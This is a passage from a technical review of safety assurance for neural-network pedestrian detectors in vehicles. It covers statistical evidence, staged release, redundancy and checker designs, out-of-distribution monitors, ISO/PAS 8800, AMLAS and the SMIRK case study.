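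This confidence is hard to justify for a retrained network. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine learning system may cause its failure probability to rise and fall without any clear improvement. The assessor would want to know which images the developers added, what else changed and whether old successes had become failures. Much of this is evidence about how the developers made the change, so the assessor again needs design-level assurance to keep that confidence after an update.

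*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a failure is repaired, it can be more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Suppose a component fails after 5,000 successes, and the assessor wants 90% confidence that the next 1,000 uses will succeed. If every failure probability was equally plausible at the outset, starting again requires 9,000 successes after the repair. Keeping the record requires about 18,500 successes in total, or 13,500 after the repair.

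### Releasing cars in stages

Developers could also start by making a more limited safety claim. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the risk of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit, rather than trying to show that a car is safe for its whole life.

The assessor starts with a probability that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, the assessor assumes the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. A car that fails very often would probably have failed already, and one that almost never fails poses little risk in the next stage. The worst rate is in between, low enough that the car could have driven this far without failing but high enough to make a failure likely soon. The table shows how much prior confidence the assessor needs to be 95% confident that the next stage will pass without a mishap.

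| Length of the next stage, relative to all driving so far | Prior confidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.04 times | 7% |
| 0.2 times | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

With little prior evidence, a developer can justify only very short stages of driving. With no prior evidence, the worst case is a car that fails almost immediately, so the method can't justify any driving. At the other end of the table, where prior evidence is strongest, the driving adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed.

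Bishop and colleagues also work through an early road trial. The developer has 80% prior confidence in a very low accident rate and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap, so the fleet can drive another three times the distance it has already driven. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The fleet has then completed 13 car-months, which justifies another 39, so the nine cars can continue for 4.3 months.

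A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. Suppose the evidence supports *k* times as much driving as the fleet has done so far. If cars join at a steady rate, the time until the next decision, as a multiple of the time since production began, is

√(*k* + 1) − 1

For *k* = 5, this is about 1.45, so one year without a mishap supports roughly another 17 months. If the manufacturer doubles production after five years, the supported period falls from 7.2 years to 5.8.

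The forecast assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes, and a single mishap eliminates the confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for vehicles in places such as mines and factories, and for the early operation of consumer cars. The method allows frequent updates only if the developer can show that the updates do not make the car less safe.

Passenger aircraft also enter service in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers a case in which flight tests provide about 1,000 flights before certification, while aircraft of the Airbus A320 series have made more than 62 million. The tests cannot support confidence in all the flights the type will ever make. Together with evidence of careful development, they may support confidence in six months of flying by the first few aircraft, and those flights then help to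 justify the next six months. Staged release therefore reduces how much design evidence is needed at the start, but does not remove the need for it.

### Tuning to the test

Test statistics can mislead if developers keep trying until they pass. A detector exactly at the permitted miss rate has a 5% chance of passing the test of 30,000 clean encounters. If the developers train 20 such versions and test each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they instead reuse the same images and retrain on the misses, the network will eventually learn the test images.

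An assessor can largely prevent this by keeping the test images secret, recording every attempt and using a new sample after each failure. Each attempt adds to the cost, which also discourages developers from submitting a version before it is ready.

It is harder to tune a system to crash records, because nobody knows in advance which crashes they will contain. An operator could still improve its figures by choosing quiet streets, but Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood removes much of that advantage. Surrogate measures, such as the hard-braking counts that companies like Tesla can collect in large numbers, are easier to influence, because a developer could make cars brake more gently without preventing any crashes. Zhao and colleagues also warn against basing safety claims on trends in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over.

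### A good average with a known defect

Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and investigators discover that its detector fails to detect people standing beside a certain kind of bus shelter. The average crash rate is still excellent, but anyone who knows about the defect can tell where the next injury is likely to happen. If a city then installs a thousand of these shelters, every car will have the same problem on the same day, because they all run the same weights.

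In the United States, a manufacturer could not safely rely on the average to defend such a car. The regulator can act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Philip Koopman's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the regulator has not historically considered whether a vehicle is safer than human drivers on balance when making its decisions.

Crash records can help investigators find defects like this. A breakdown by crash type may show an unexpected cluster, and a single well-documented crash can reveal the cause. But investigators then have to examine the images, the training data and the software, which means studying the design.

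### Which claims survive

Statistics are not enough to justify releasing a new car when the claim concerns deaths or other very rare failures, because the test distances required are too long. They are better suited to modest requirements. For example, SMIRK's detector is allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and a fair sample can show whether it stays within that limit. Even then, someone has to derive the 7% from the hazards of the whole car and show that the sample matches the roads where the car will drive.

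After long operation, crash counts can settle some questions that no design review could. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its service causes fewer injuries, and fewer serious injuries, than human drivers in the same cities. The lack of a complete specification for a neural network would give an assessor little reason to doubt that conclusion. The conclusion does not yet extend to deaths, a very different software release or another company's car. The record also could not have justified the fleet's initial deployment, because it did not exist yet.

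The best-supported claim is that assessors of a neural network need statistics but should not accept them alone. Without counting, they cannot know how often a detector misses pedestrians, since nobody can work that out from the weights. Good design evidence also leaves doubts that only operation can reduce. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system has a mishap probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission, but thinks it could be 10⁻² if the safety argument is wrong:

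0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The 10% doubt makes the overall figure 10,000 times worse than the one in the safety argument. Safe operation without surprises gradually reduces that doubt. A second line of evidence can also limit its effect. If that evidence guaranteed a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ even when the main argument was wrong, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Such doubt is realistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which thorough assessment before operation proved badly wrong.

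Ullrich and colleagues also fit best with this combined position, although their call for a shift to data-based assurance could be read as support for substitution. In addition to counting failures, their approach includes checking the assumptions built into the training data, detecting unfamiliar inputs during driving, testing in simulation, and moving gradually to real roads under trained supervision. They reject putting systems on the road without prior validation and see value in safety cases. They leave the details of their approach to future research, so an assessor could not yet use it as a procedure.

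Britain's nuclear regulator already asks for both kinds of evidence. According to Bishop and colleagues, a safety argument for the regulator needs one "leg" that shows excellent production and another that provides independent confidence, including from statistical testing. Nuclear engineers have usually applied this approach to systems that are one of several layers of protection, so no single system has to meet an extreme target.

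## Using monitors and redundancy to reduce what the network must prove

Car makers can also build in layers of protection, so that a trained network does not have to meet a strict safety requirement alone. ISO 26262 has a procedure for this, called ASIL decomposition. Developers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, assign them to separate parts of the system, and develop each part to a lower grade than the original. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists four permitted splits:

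| Original grade | One part | The other part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASIL D | C(D) | A(D) |
| ASIL D | B(D) | B(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) | A(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) | A(B) |

The letter in brackets records the original grade. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the grades in each split add up to the original. ISO 26262 also lets developers leave the full grade with one part, written D(D), and apply only ordinary quality management to the other. This split is attractive for a neural network because nearly all the required safety evidence then concerns a conventional checker.

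*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* gives three reasons to decompose a requirement: a part may be too complex to meet a high grade, meeting it may cost too much, or the supplier may not have followed ISO 26262. A pedestrian-detection network fits the first reason well. The software tables that Salay and Czarnecki analysed highly recommend independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D, for example with different software in each path.

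According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the procedure requires that each part be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself and that the two parts be sufficiently independent.

### A radar check on the pedestrian detector

In a doer/checker design, one component (the doer) performs the complicated task, and a simpler one (the checker) compares the result with a safety rule and can override it. Take a driverless version of SMIRK in which missing a pedestrian is an ASIL C hazard. The developers could assign B(C) to a radar checker and A(C) to the network. The checker would work as follows:

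1. The network searches the camera image for pedestrians, and the driving software chooses a speed based on the result.
2. Meanwhile, the radar measures the distance to each object from the delay of its echo, and the closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency.
3. Ordinary code discards objects outside the car's path and calculates the time to collision for the rest.
4. The code compares that time with the last moment at which full braking would still stop the car. At 50 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres and a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 4 metres, so the limit for a stationary object is 16 metres, or about 1.2 seconds.
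5. If an object is inside the limit and the car is not already braking hard, the checker applies the brakes, whatever the network's output.

The checker brakes for any sufficiently large object in the way, so it doesn't need a definition of "pedestrian", and a reviewer can read all its code. The network is still useful because it can brake much earlier and more gently.

SMIRK, by contrast, brakes only if the radar finds an object and the network identifies a pedestrian, so a miss by either one leaves the car without automatic braking. Neither part can meet the braking requirement on its own, so the developers cannot split that requirement between them. Either part can prevent ghost braking, however, by not confirming a pedestrian. An assessor has to check redundancy separately for each hazard, because the same two components can be redundant for one and not for another.

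Even a valid split does not tell anyone how often the radar and the network will miss the same pedestrian.

### When both miss the same pedestrian

Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the radar checker misses one in 1,000. The probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(radar misses, given that the network misses)

If the failures are independent, the second factor is the radar's ordinary miss rate, and the result is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million. If the radar also fails in 10% of the network's misses, the result is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. That is a hundred times worse, although each component's miss rate is the same. Testing the two components separately would not reveal the difference.

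In a common-cause failure, a single condition defeats both components, even if they share no parts. For example, suppose that 1% of encounters happen in very heavy rain, where the network misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar misses 10%, and that neither misses anyone in other weather. The overall rates are again one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Even if the misses in the rain are independent, both components miss in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ of all encounters.

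Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two such channels, A and B:

P(both fail) = *p*(A) · *p*(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

Here θ is the probability that a channel fails on a particular kind of encounter, and the covariance measures how strongly the two channels tend to fail on the same kinds of encounter. In the rain example, the covariance makes up 99% of the total. Littlewood and Rushby also cite experiments with separately developed programs, which showed that engineers cannot assume failures are independent. Using different designs can still help a lot, but it is hard to know how much for a particular system.

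Measuring the dependence between the network and the radar takes as much testing as measuring their joint failure rate directly. By the zero-failure calculation for a single channel, a claim of one joint miss in 10 million encounters needs about 30 million encounters. Showing that the radar fails in no more than one in 1,000 of the network's misses takes about 3,000 misses, which also requires about 30 million encounters. Showing that it fails in at most 10% of them takes only 29 misses, or roughly 290,000 encounters. A developer with a realistic test budget can therefore support a joint miss rate of one in 100,000, but not the one in 10 million that comes from multiplying the two failure rates.

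One way to avoid so much testing is to look for evidence that the two channels reach their answers independently. For driverless trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) proposes comparing which pixels were essential to each channel's answer, and multiplying the two error rates if those pixels are statistically independent. Fog, snow and sandstorms remain a common cause of failure that the designers cannot remove. The paper's calculation excludes such weather because at least one channel is expected to detect it and report a fault, but that expectation needs its own evidence.

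### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody expected it to be free of faults, but it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer could plausibly claim that its design had no faults.

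For the simple channel, Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If *p*(A) is the complex channel's failure probability and *p*(B) the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, then

P(system fails) ≤ *p*(A) · *p*(B)

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect depends on its whole design, so it does not change from one demand to the next, even when a difficult demand makes A more likely to fail. Multiplying the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect therefore gives an upper bound on the probability that the system fails. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

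An assessor does not know either probability exactly, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for faults common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*(A) · *p*(B), approximately

With values they consider plausible, this is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of the total comes from *C*, so improving the channels alone cannot bring the result below 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance also recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about common-cause failure.

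The argument holds only if the simple channel can be analyzed very thoroughly, preferably with a machine-checked proof, and the channels share very little. A single failure of the simple channel in final testing refutes the claim that it is perfect, and the developers must then replace it.

The radar checker does not meet these conditions as a whole. It misses one pedestrian in 1,000, so it is certainly imperfect, *p*(B) is 1, and the bound is no better than the network's own miss rate. The argument can cover only the checker's software. If there is a 1% chance that this software contains a relevant fault, the total for the rain example is

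10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

before any allowance for *C*. The first term is the probability that the network misses someone the radar cannot detect, and the second covers faults in the software. A complete proof of the software would improve the total by only 9%, whereas a sensor that copes better with rain could improve it a great deal. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a miss rate of one in 1,000 is far from that as well.

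### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor estimates whether the current input resembles the network's training data, as SMIRK's additional image check does. It usually calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that engineers choose. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that monitors have to detect both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and gradual shifts.

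Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, tested such a monitor on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short driving scenes. The monitor was meant to identify as unknown any object from nine classes that a lidar detector had not learned. It compares the detector's internal description of each object with text such as "This object is a pedestrian", and treats the object as unknown if it matches none of the known classes well. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known objects, 37% to 39% of the unknown ones still passed as known, depending on the version of the detector, compared with 63% to 70% using the detector's own confidence score. At that threshold, the monitor would also wrongly flag an average of one known object per scan in a street with 20 of them. It can only judge objects that the detector has already found.

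A network may also miss a pedestrian who looks entirely familiar. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs could identify images in which a YOLO network had missed a person. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a miss gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen image without one. The standard methods scored 52% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

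Their own monitor, trained on examples of misses, scored 93%. When it rejected 5% of the good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. The benefit was smaller on images with rain, snow or fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These were general photographs rather than driving data. A car would also have to respond to a rejected image by slowing down or relying on another sensor, whereas the test could simply discard it.

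Results on driving data are much weaker. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a monitor to predict when a lidar detector had missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. Using the detector's internal activity over several successive frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 68.6% to 70.4%. The detector had missed at least one road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. The last column of the table follows from those counts.

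| Frames with a miss that the monitor caught | Good frames that set off a false alarm | Alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

An alarm on every frame would have been correct 15% of the time, so the monitor adds very little at the 95% setting. Even at the 50% setting, it would raise about 24 false alarms per minute at the data set's two frames per second. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

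A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but this delays detection. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the task as detecting when a network's prediction errors change, and measures both the delay and the average time between false alarms. A longer delay is acceptable when the monitor is detecting that a car has gradually left its operational design domain, but less so when a pedestrian is involved, since a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second.

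Given these results, an assessor could not assign the larger share of a split requirement to a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The better monitors also contain trained networks and need the same kinds of evidence as the detector. Monitors are more useful for decisions that can tolerate mistakes, such as reducing speed slightly or saving images for retraining. How much credit they deserve in a safety case depends on the other evidence.

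### False alarms and unsafe shutdowns

A checker that can brake can also brake for no reason. Suppose a car has three sensors, each of which makes the wrong decision once in 1,000 times, whether by missing an obstacle or by reporting one that is not there. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Rule | Missed obstacle | Unnecessary braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake if any sensor calls for it | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
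| Brake if at least two do | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Brake only if all three do | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Ghost braking was ASIL D in the earlier example, and a radar checker with full control of the brakes can cause it on its own. The developers therefore cannot use the network to justify a lower grade for the checker's requirement not to brake unnecessarily. Adding the checker relaxes one requirement on the network but creates a strict new one for the checker. A late trigger, like the 1.2-second limit above, reduces the problem because the checker intervenes less often.

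Littlewood and Rushby reach a similar conclusion for monitors in aircraft. A monitor gives a large benefit even if there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it is imperfect at catching failures. The chance that it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms may have to be as low as one in a million, unless false alarms do little harm or testing shows that they are rare.

In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a fault.

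Suppressing false alarms can make a monitor dependent on the system it checks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings. One of the main computers had a fault that the system did not classify as a failure, so the independent warning never reached the crew.

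A checker in a car loses its independence in the same way if it relies on the detector's list of objects. It can confirm that the planned path avoids everything on the list, but the list won't include a pedestrian the network missed. The checker needs its own sensor, preferably one with different weaknesses. Monitors that read the network's internal activity, such as the one by Yatbaz and colleagues, do not provide this independence.

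Switching the system off is not always safe either. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a car is safe once a faulty function is turned off. That assumption is reasonable for SMIRK, because the driver is still driving. An automated car on a motorway has to keep steering, so its checker needs a second system that can take over.

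End-to-end networks leave a checker with less to examine. When a car has a separate detector and planner, the checker can compare the detected objects and the planned path with the radar data. If a single network turns camera images into steering commands, the checker can only calculate where the current steering will take the car and look for obstacles there. It may not detect that the network has missed a pedestrian until the car is already heading for them. Designers can give the checker more time by having the network output a path for the next few seconds.

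### NVIDIA's and Mobileye's designs

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV driving system combines an end-to-end network with conventional software. According to NVIDIA, one software stack runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in video and language and produces driving actions, and the other is a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses DRIVE AV, and NVIDIA describes the second stack in that car as a parallel classical safety stack that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The CLA version is a driver-assistance system, so the human driver also supervises it.

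NVIDIA's product page does not explain how the car chooses between the two stacks when they disagree. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that chief executive Jensen Huang listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system, which suggests that this component makes the choice. An assessor would want to know how simple it is and which sensors it depends on, because every decision passes through it.

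Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, announced in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) that it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. It now combines subsystems through a method it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary produces an answer, such as the position of the lane, and the Guardian checks whether that answer is valid. If it is not, the car uses the Fallback's answer.

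In Mobileye's example of deciding whether to brake, the camera is the Primary, radar is the Guardian and lidar is the Fallback, which amounts to a two-out-of-three vote. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that the company objects to the simpler rule of braking whenever any sensor signals a need to brake, because it would triple unnecessary braking. Primary-Guardian-Fallback also works for questions without a yes-or-no answer, where subsystems cannot simply vote.

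According to a Mobileye theorem about this design, if each subsystem fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the probability that the combination fails is of the order of ε². The figure is about 3ε², because any two of the three subsystems failing together can produce a wrong answer. To reach one failure in 10 million, each subsystem would need a failure rate of about 1.8 in 10,000. A developer could demonstrate that rate with about 16,000 failure-free encounters per subsystem, instead of 30 million for the whole system. But if the Guardian also fails in 10% of the cases where the Primary fails, the combined rate is at least 1.8 in 100,000, about 180 times the target.

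The theorem therefore shifts the burden of proof from the reliability of each subsystem to whether the subsystems fail independently. Using different sensors is a good reason to expect fewer joint failures, but a common cause such as heavy rain could still make them fail together. Mobileye counts a perception error as a failure only if it inevitably leads to a crash, so its failure rates are not comparable with a count of missed pedestrians. The company itself says that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient to show that a self-driving system is safe.

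Outside bodies have confirmed much less than the makers claim. The CLA won a top award from Euro NCAP, which tests how well a whole car protects people and avoids crashes. That award is only weak evidence that the classical stack would catch a rare mistake by the end-to-end network. NVIDIA calls the classical stack "safety-certified" but doesn't name the certifier or the standard on its product page.

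NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory where customers can check that they have integrated its safety products correctly. According to NVIDIA, the American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory for AI functional safety. This accreditation covers the laboratory's competence to carry out inspections and does not certify any particular car. For both NVIDIA and Mobileye, an assessor most needs to know how often the redundant parts fail together on real roads, but no outside assessor appears to have published that figure.

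## Building a safety argument for a trained component

Monitors and redundancy can reduce the safety requirement on a network, but some of it usually remains. The developer then needs an argument that an assessor can follow from a claim, such as "the detector misses few enough pedestrians", to the evidence for it. Car makers now have an ISO document on how to build such an argument for AI, and SMIRK's developers have published a complete argument.

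### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It is mainly about machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It covers both AI that performs a function, such as SMIRK's pedestrian detector, and AI that acts as a safety mechanism, such as SMIRK's trained check that rejects unfamiliar images.

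ISO/PAS 8800 divides the risks of an AI component between two existing standards. The developer follows ISO 26262, adapted for AI, for malfunctions such as a memory fault that corrupts the detector's weights, and an extended version of ISO 21448 for performance insufficiencies. ISO 21448 covers only functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, but ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI outside that scope. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. Hazard analysis remains part of the older standards, so the team should already know how serious a missed pedestrian would be.

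The developers' work then has seven parts:

1. They turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component. This includes defining the inputs it must handle, limiting the errors in its output, and choosing metrics and thresholds.
2. They analyse how the data could lead to unsafe behaviour and write requirements for each data set. Then they design, build, check and maintain the data sets.
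3. They choose a type of model, the architecture around it and measures for its development. They also have to justify their confidence in the software tools they use for training.
4. They test the component by itself and as part of the system, and decide how to divide the work between simulation and physical tests.
5. They carry out a safety analysis, partly using the test results, to understand what causes the component's errors and what harm these could do.
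6. They combine the evidence in an assurance argument, with both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and evaluate whether it is convincing.
7. After release, they collect data from cars on the road, re-evaluate the argument periodically, and retrain and revalidate the component where necessary.

ISO explains in the document's introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for the document to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It gives the assessor an agreed list of topics but no criteria for passing, so the developer has to decide how many pedestrians a detector may miss, how many test images are enough and which groups of people to examine separately.

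ISO/PAS 8800 also adapts ideas, such as redundancy patterns, from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the general report on AI and functional safety. It does not use that report's three technology classes, though ISO notes that class I corresponds to AI for which ISO 26262 is already sufficient. The related ISO/IEC TS 22440 is unfinished.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers who want a more detailed procedure can use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues designed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, rather than for generative models such as chatbots (*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). For each stage, AMLAS supplies a partly completed diagram of claims and evidence that developers complete for their own system.

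Borg and colleagues followed all six stages for SMIRK and produced the 34 documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

| Stage | What the developers have to show | What SMIRK's developers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Which hazards the component affects, and in what conditions | Restricted SMIRK to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian |
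| Requirements | That the component's requirements reflect the system's | Wrote numerical targets and held a formal inspection of the requirements |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Generated 5,028 short simulated scenarios |
| Training | That the model meets its requirements in the developers' own tests | Tested it on 139,526 images |
| Verification | That it also meets them on data that had no influence on training | Had engineers from another company test it on 208,884 images |
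| Deployment | That the component works inside the complete system | Ran 38 driving scenarios, then repeated them with small random changes |

The stages are meant to feed back into each other. If verification reveals a condition in which the model fails, the developers may have to rewrite a requirement and collect more data. Paterson and colleagues also insist that a model is safe only in a particular context. In their example, a road-sign detector might identify a stop sign correctly but place it in the wrong lane, so that the car brakes on a motorway for a sign at the exit.

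SMIRK's pedestrians were eight figures from the simulator's catalogue, each walking or running through the same 616 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios showed simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. Borg and colleagues put each figure in only one data set. The network learned from two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, and the verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This split fairly tests whether the network can recognise people it has not seen, but three figures are very few.

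### SMIRK's results

The table gives the results on the verification images, with and without the check for unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
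| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

By itself, the detector produces too many false positives. Borg and colleagues had set its confidence threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on the development images, which included cylinders. The rate was 0.42% on the developers' test images, which included cones and spheres. The check solves this problem with a second network that compresses the picture of the object, tries to rebuild it, and rejects the picture if the result differs too much from the original. It rejected every simple shape, but it also rejected real pedestrians, raising the number missed within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

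The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. SMIRK's requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but Borg and colleagues report the results against a limit of 3%, which the measured 2.3% meets. One of the two limits is presumably a slip. If the original requirement is right, SMIRK fails that requirement with the check and the false-positive requirement without the check, so neither version meets all four. The independent verification nevertheless concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

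### The construction worker

Subgroup results are meant to reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Borg and colleagues found that children were the most difficult group, mainly because a distant child occupies very few pixels, but the system still missed only 0.81% of children within 50 metres.

However, their results also show a larger problem with detecting the construction worker. The check for unfamiliar images added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, of which 13 were of the woman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the worker. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images at that distance are of the worker. His miss rate there is therefore a little over 8%, above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is 3.2%.

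The detector had recognised the worker almost every time. The check probably rejected him because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether. The car braked in time in all four driving scenarios that included the worker, but four scenarios are too few to rule out a problem of this size.

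The detector also performed poorly on the 1,031 images in which the pedestrian was partly outside the picture. It missed the pedestrian in 16% of them on its own and in 22% with the check. Borg and colleagues record this weakness, which hardly affects the average because these images are only 0.5% of the total.

Subgroup results can mislead. They cover only the groups someone thought to define, and a group can be much narrower than its name suggests. The "male pedestrians" group in SMIRK's verification data contains only one man in one set of clothes, so good results for that group would have been weak evidence about other men.

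### What SMIRK's developers admit

Borg and colleagues acknowledge many limits of their evidence. Only scripted objects appear in the simulator, so the network was exposed to hardly any of the bushes, signposts and animals that it might mistake for people on a real road. They found the check so unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres that they switched it off at that range. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and a more realistic one might have changed the system test results.

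In the 25 driving scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second, and it had barely slowed down when it hit them. These collisions show that a car can hit someone even when its detection network meets its requirements.

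The 208,884 verification images come from fewer than 1,900 scenarios, so the evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests. Borg and colleagues evaluated the safety case through workshops and journal peer review, so its publication does not show that a certification company would accept it.

### Where the thresholds come from

The 93% accuracy requirement comes from an example in the original AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked it with a feasibility analysis and system tests. Such checks can show that a target is workable, but an assessor would also want to know why a detector that meets it is safe enough.

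Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated*, treat this as a separate point that needs its own argument. They describe the component's job as a contract. For every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output of the model *M* must satisfy the guarantees *G*:

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions *A* might include daylight and a clean camera, and the guarantee *G* might be that the box around the pedestrian is in the right place. Since no detector achieves this every time, the developers set a minimum probability that *G* holds when *A* does. They then have to show that this minimum is high enough for the whole car to be safe.

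Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers accept one case in 1,000 in which neither the driver nor the car brakes for a pedestrian, and that drivers fail to brake in one case in 50. If the driver and the detector fail independently, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 20, because 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000. But the limit must be lower if both tend to miss the same people, such as those in dark clothes at dusk. The threshold therefore depends on evidence about drivers, which testing the network cannot provide.

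### From a test score to a claim about the road

Test-set performance is the most direct evidence that a network does its job. Burton and colleagues set out the conditions under which a good score on a sample of images would prove that the network fulfils its contract on all of them. The sample must be able to expose the relevant faults and must represent the conditions of use. The score must measure something that matters for safety, and there must be a reason to extend the result to untested images. They found that test sets can share the biases of the training data.

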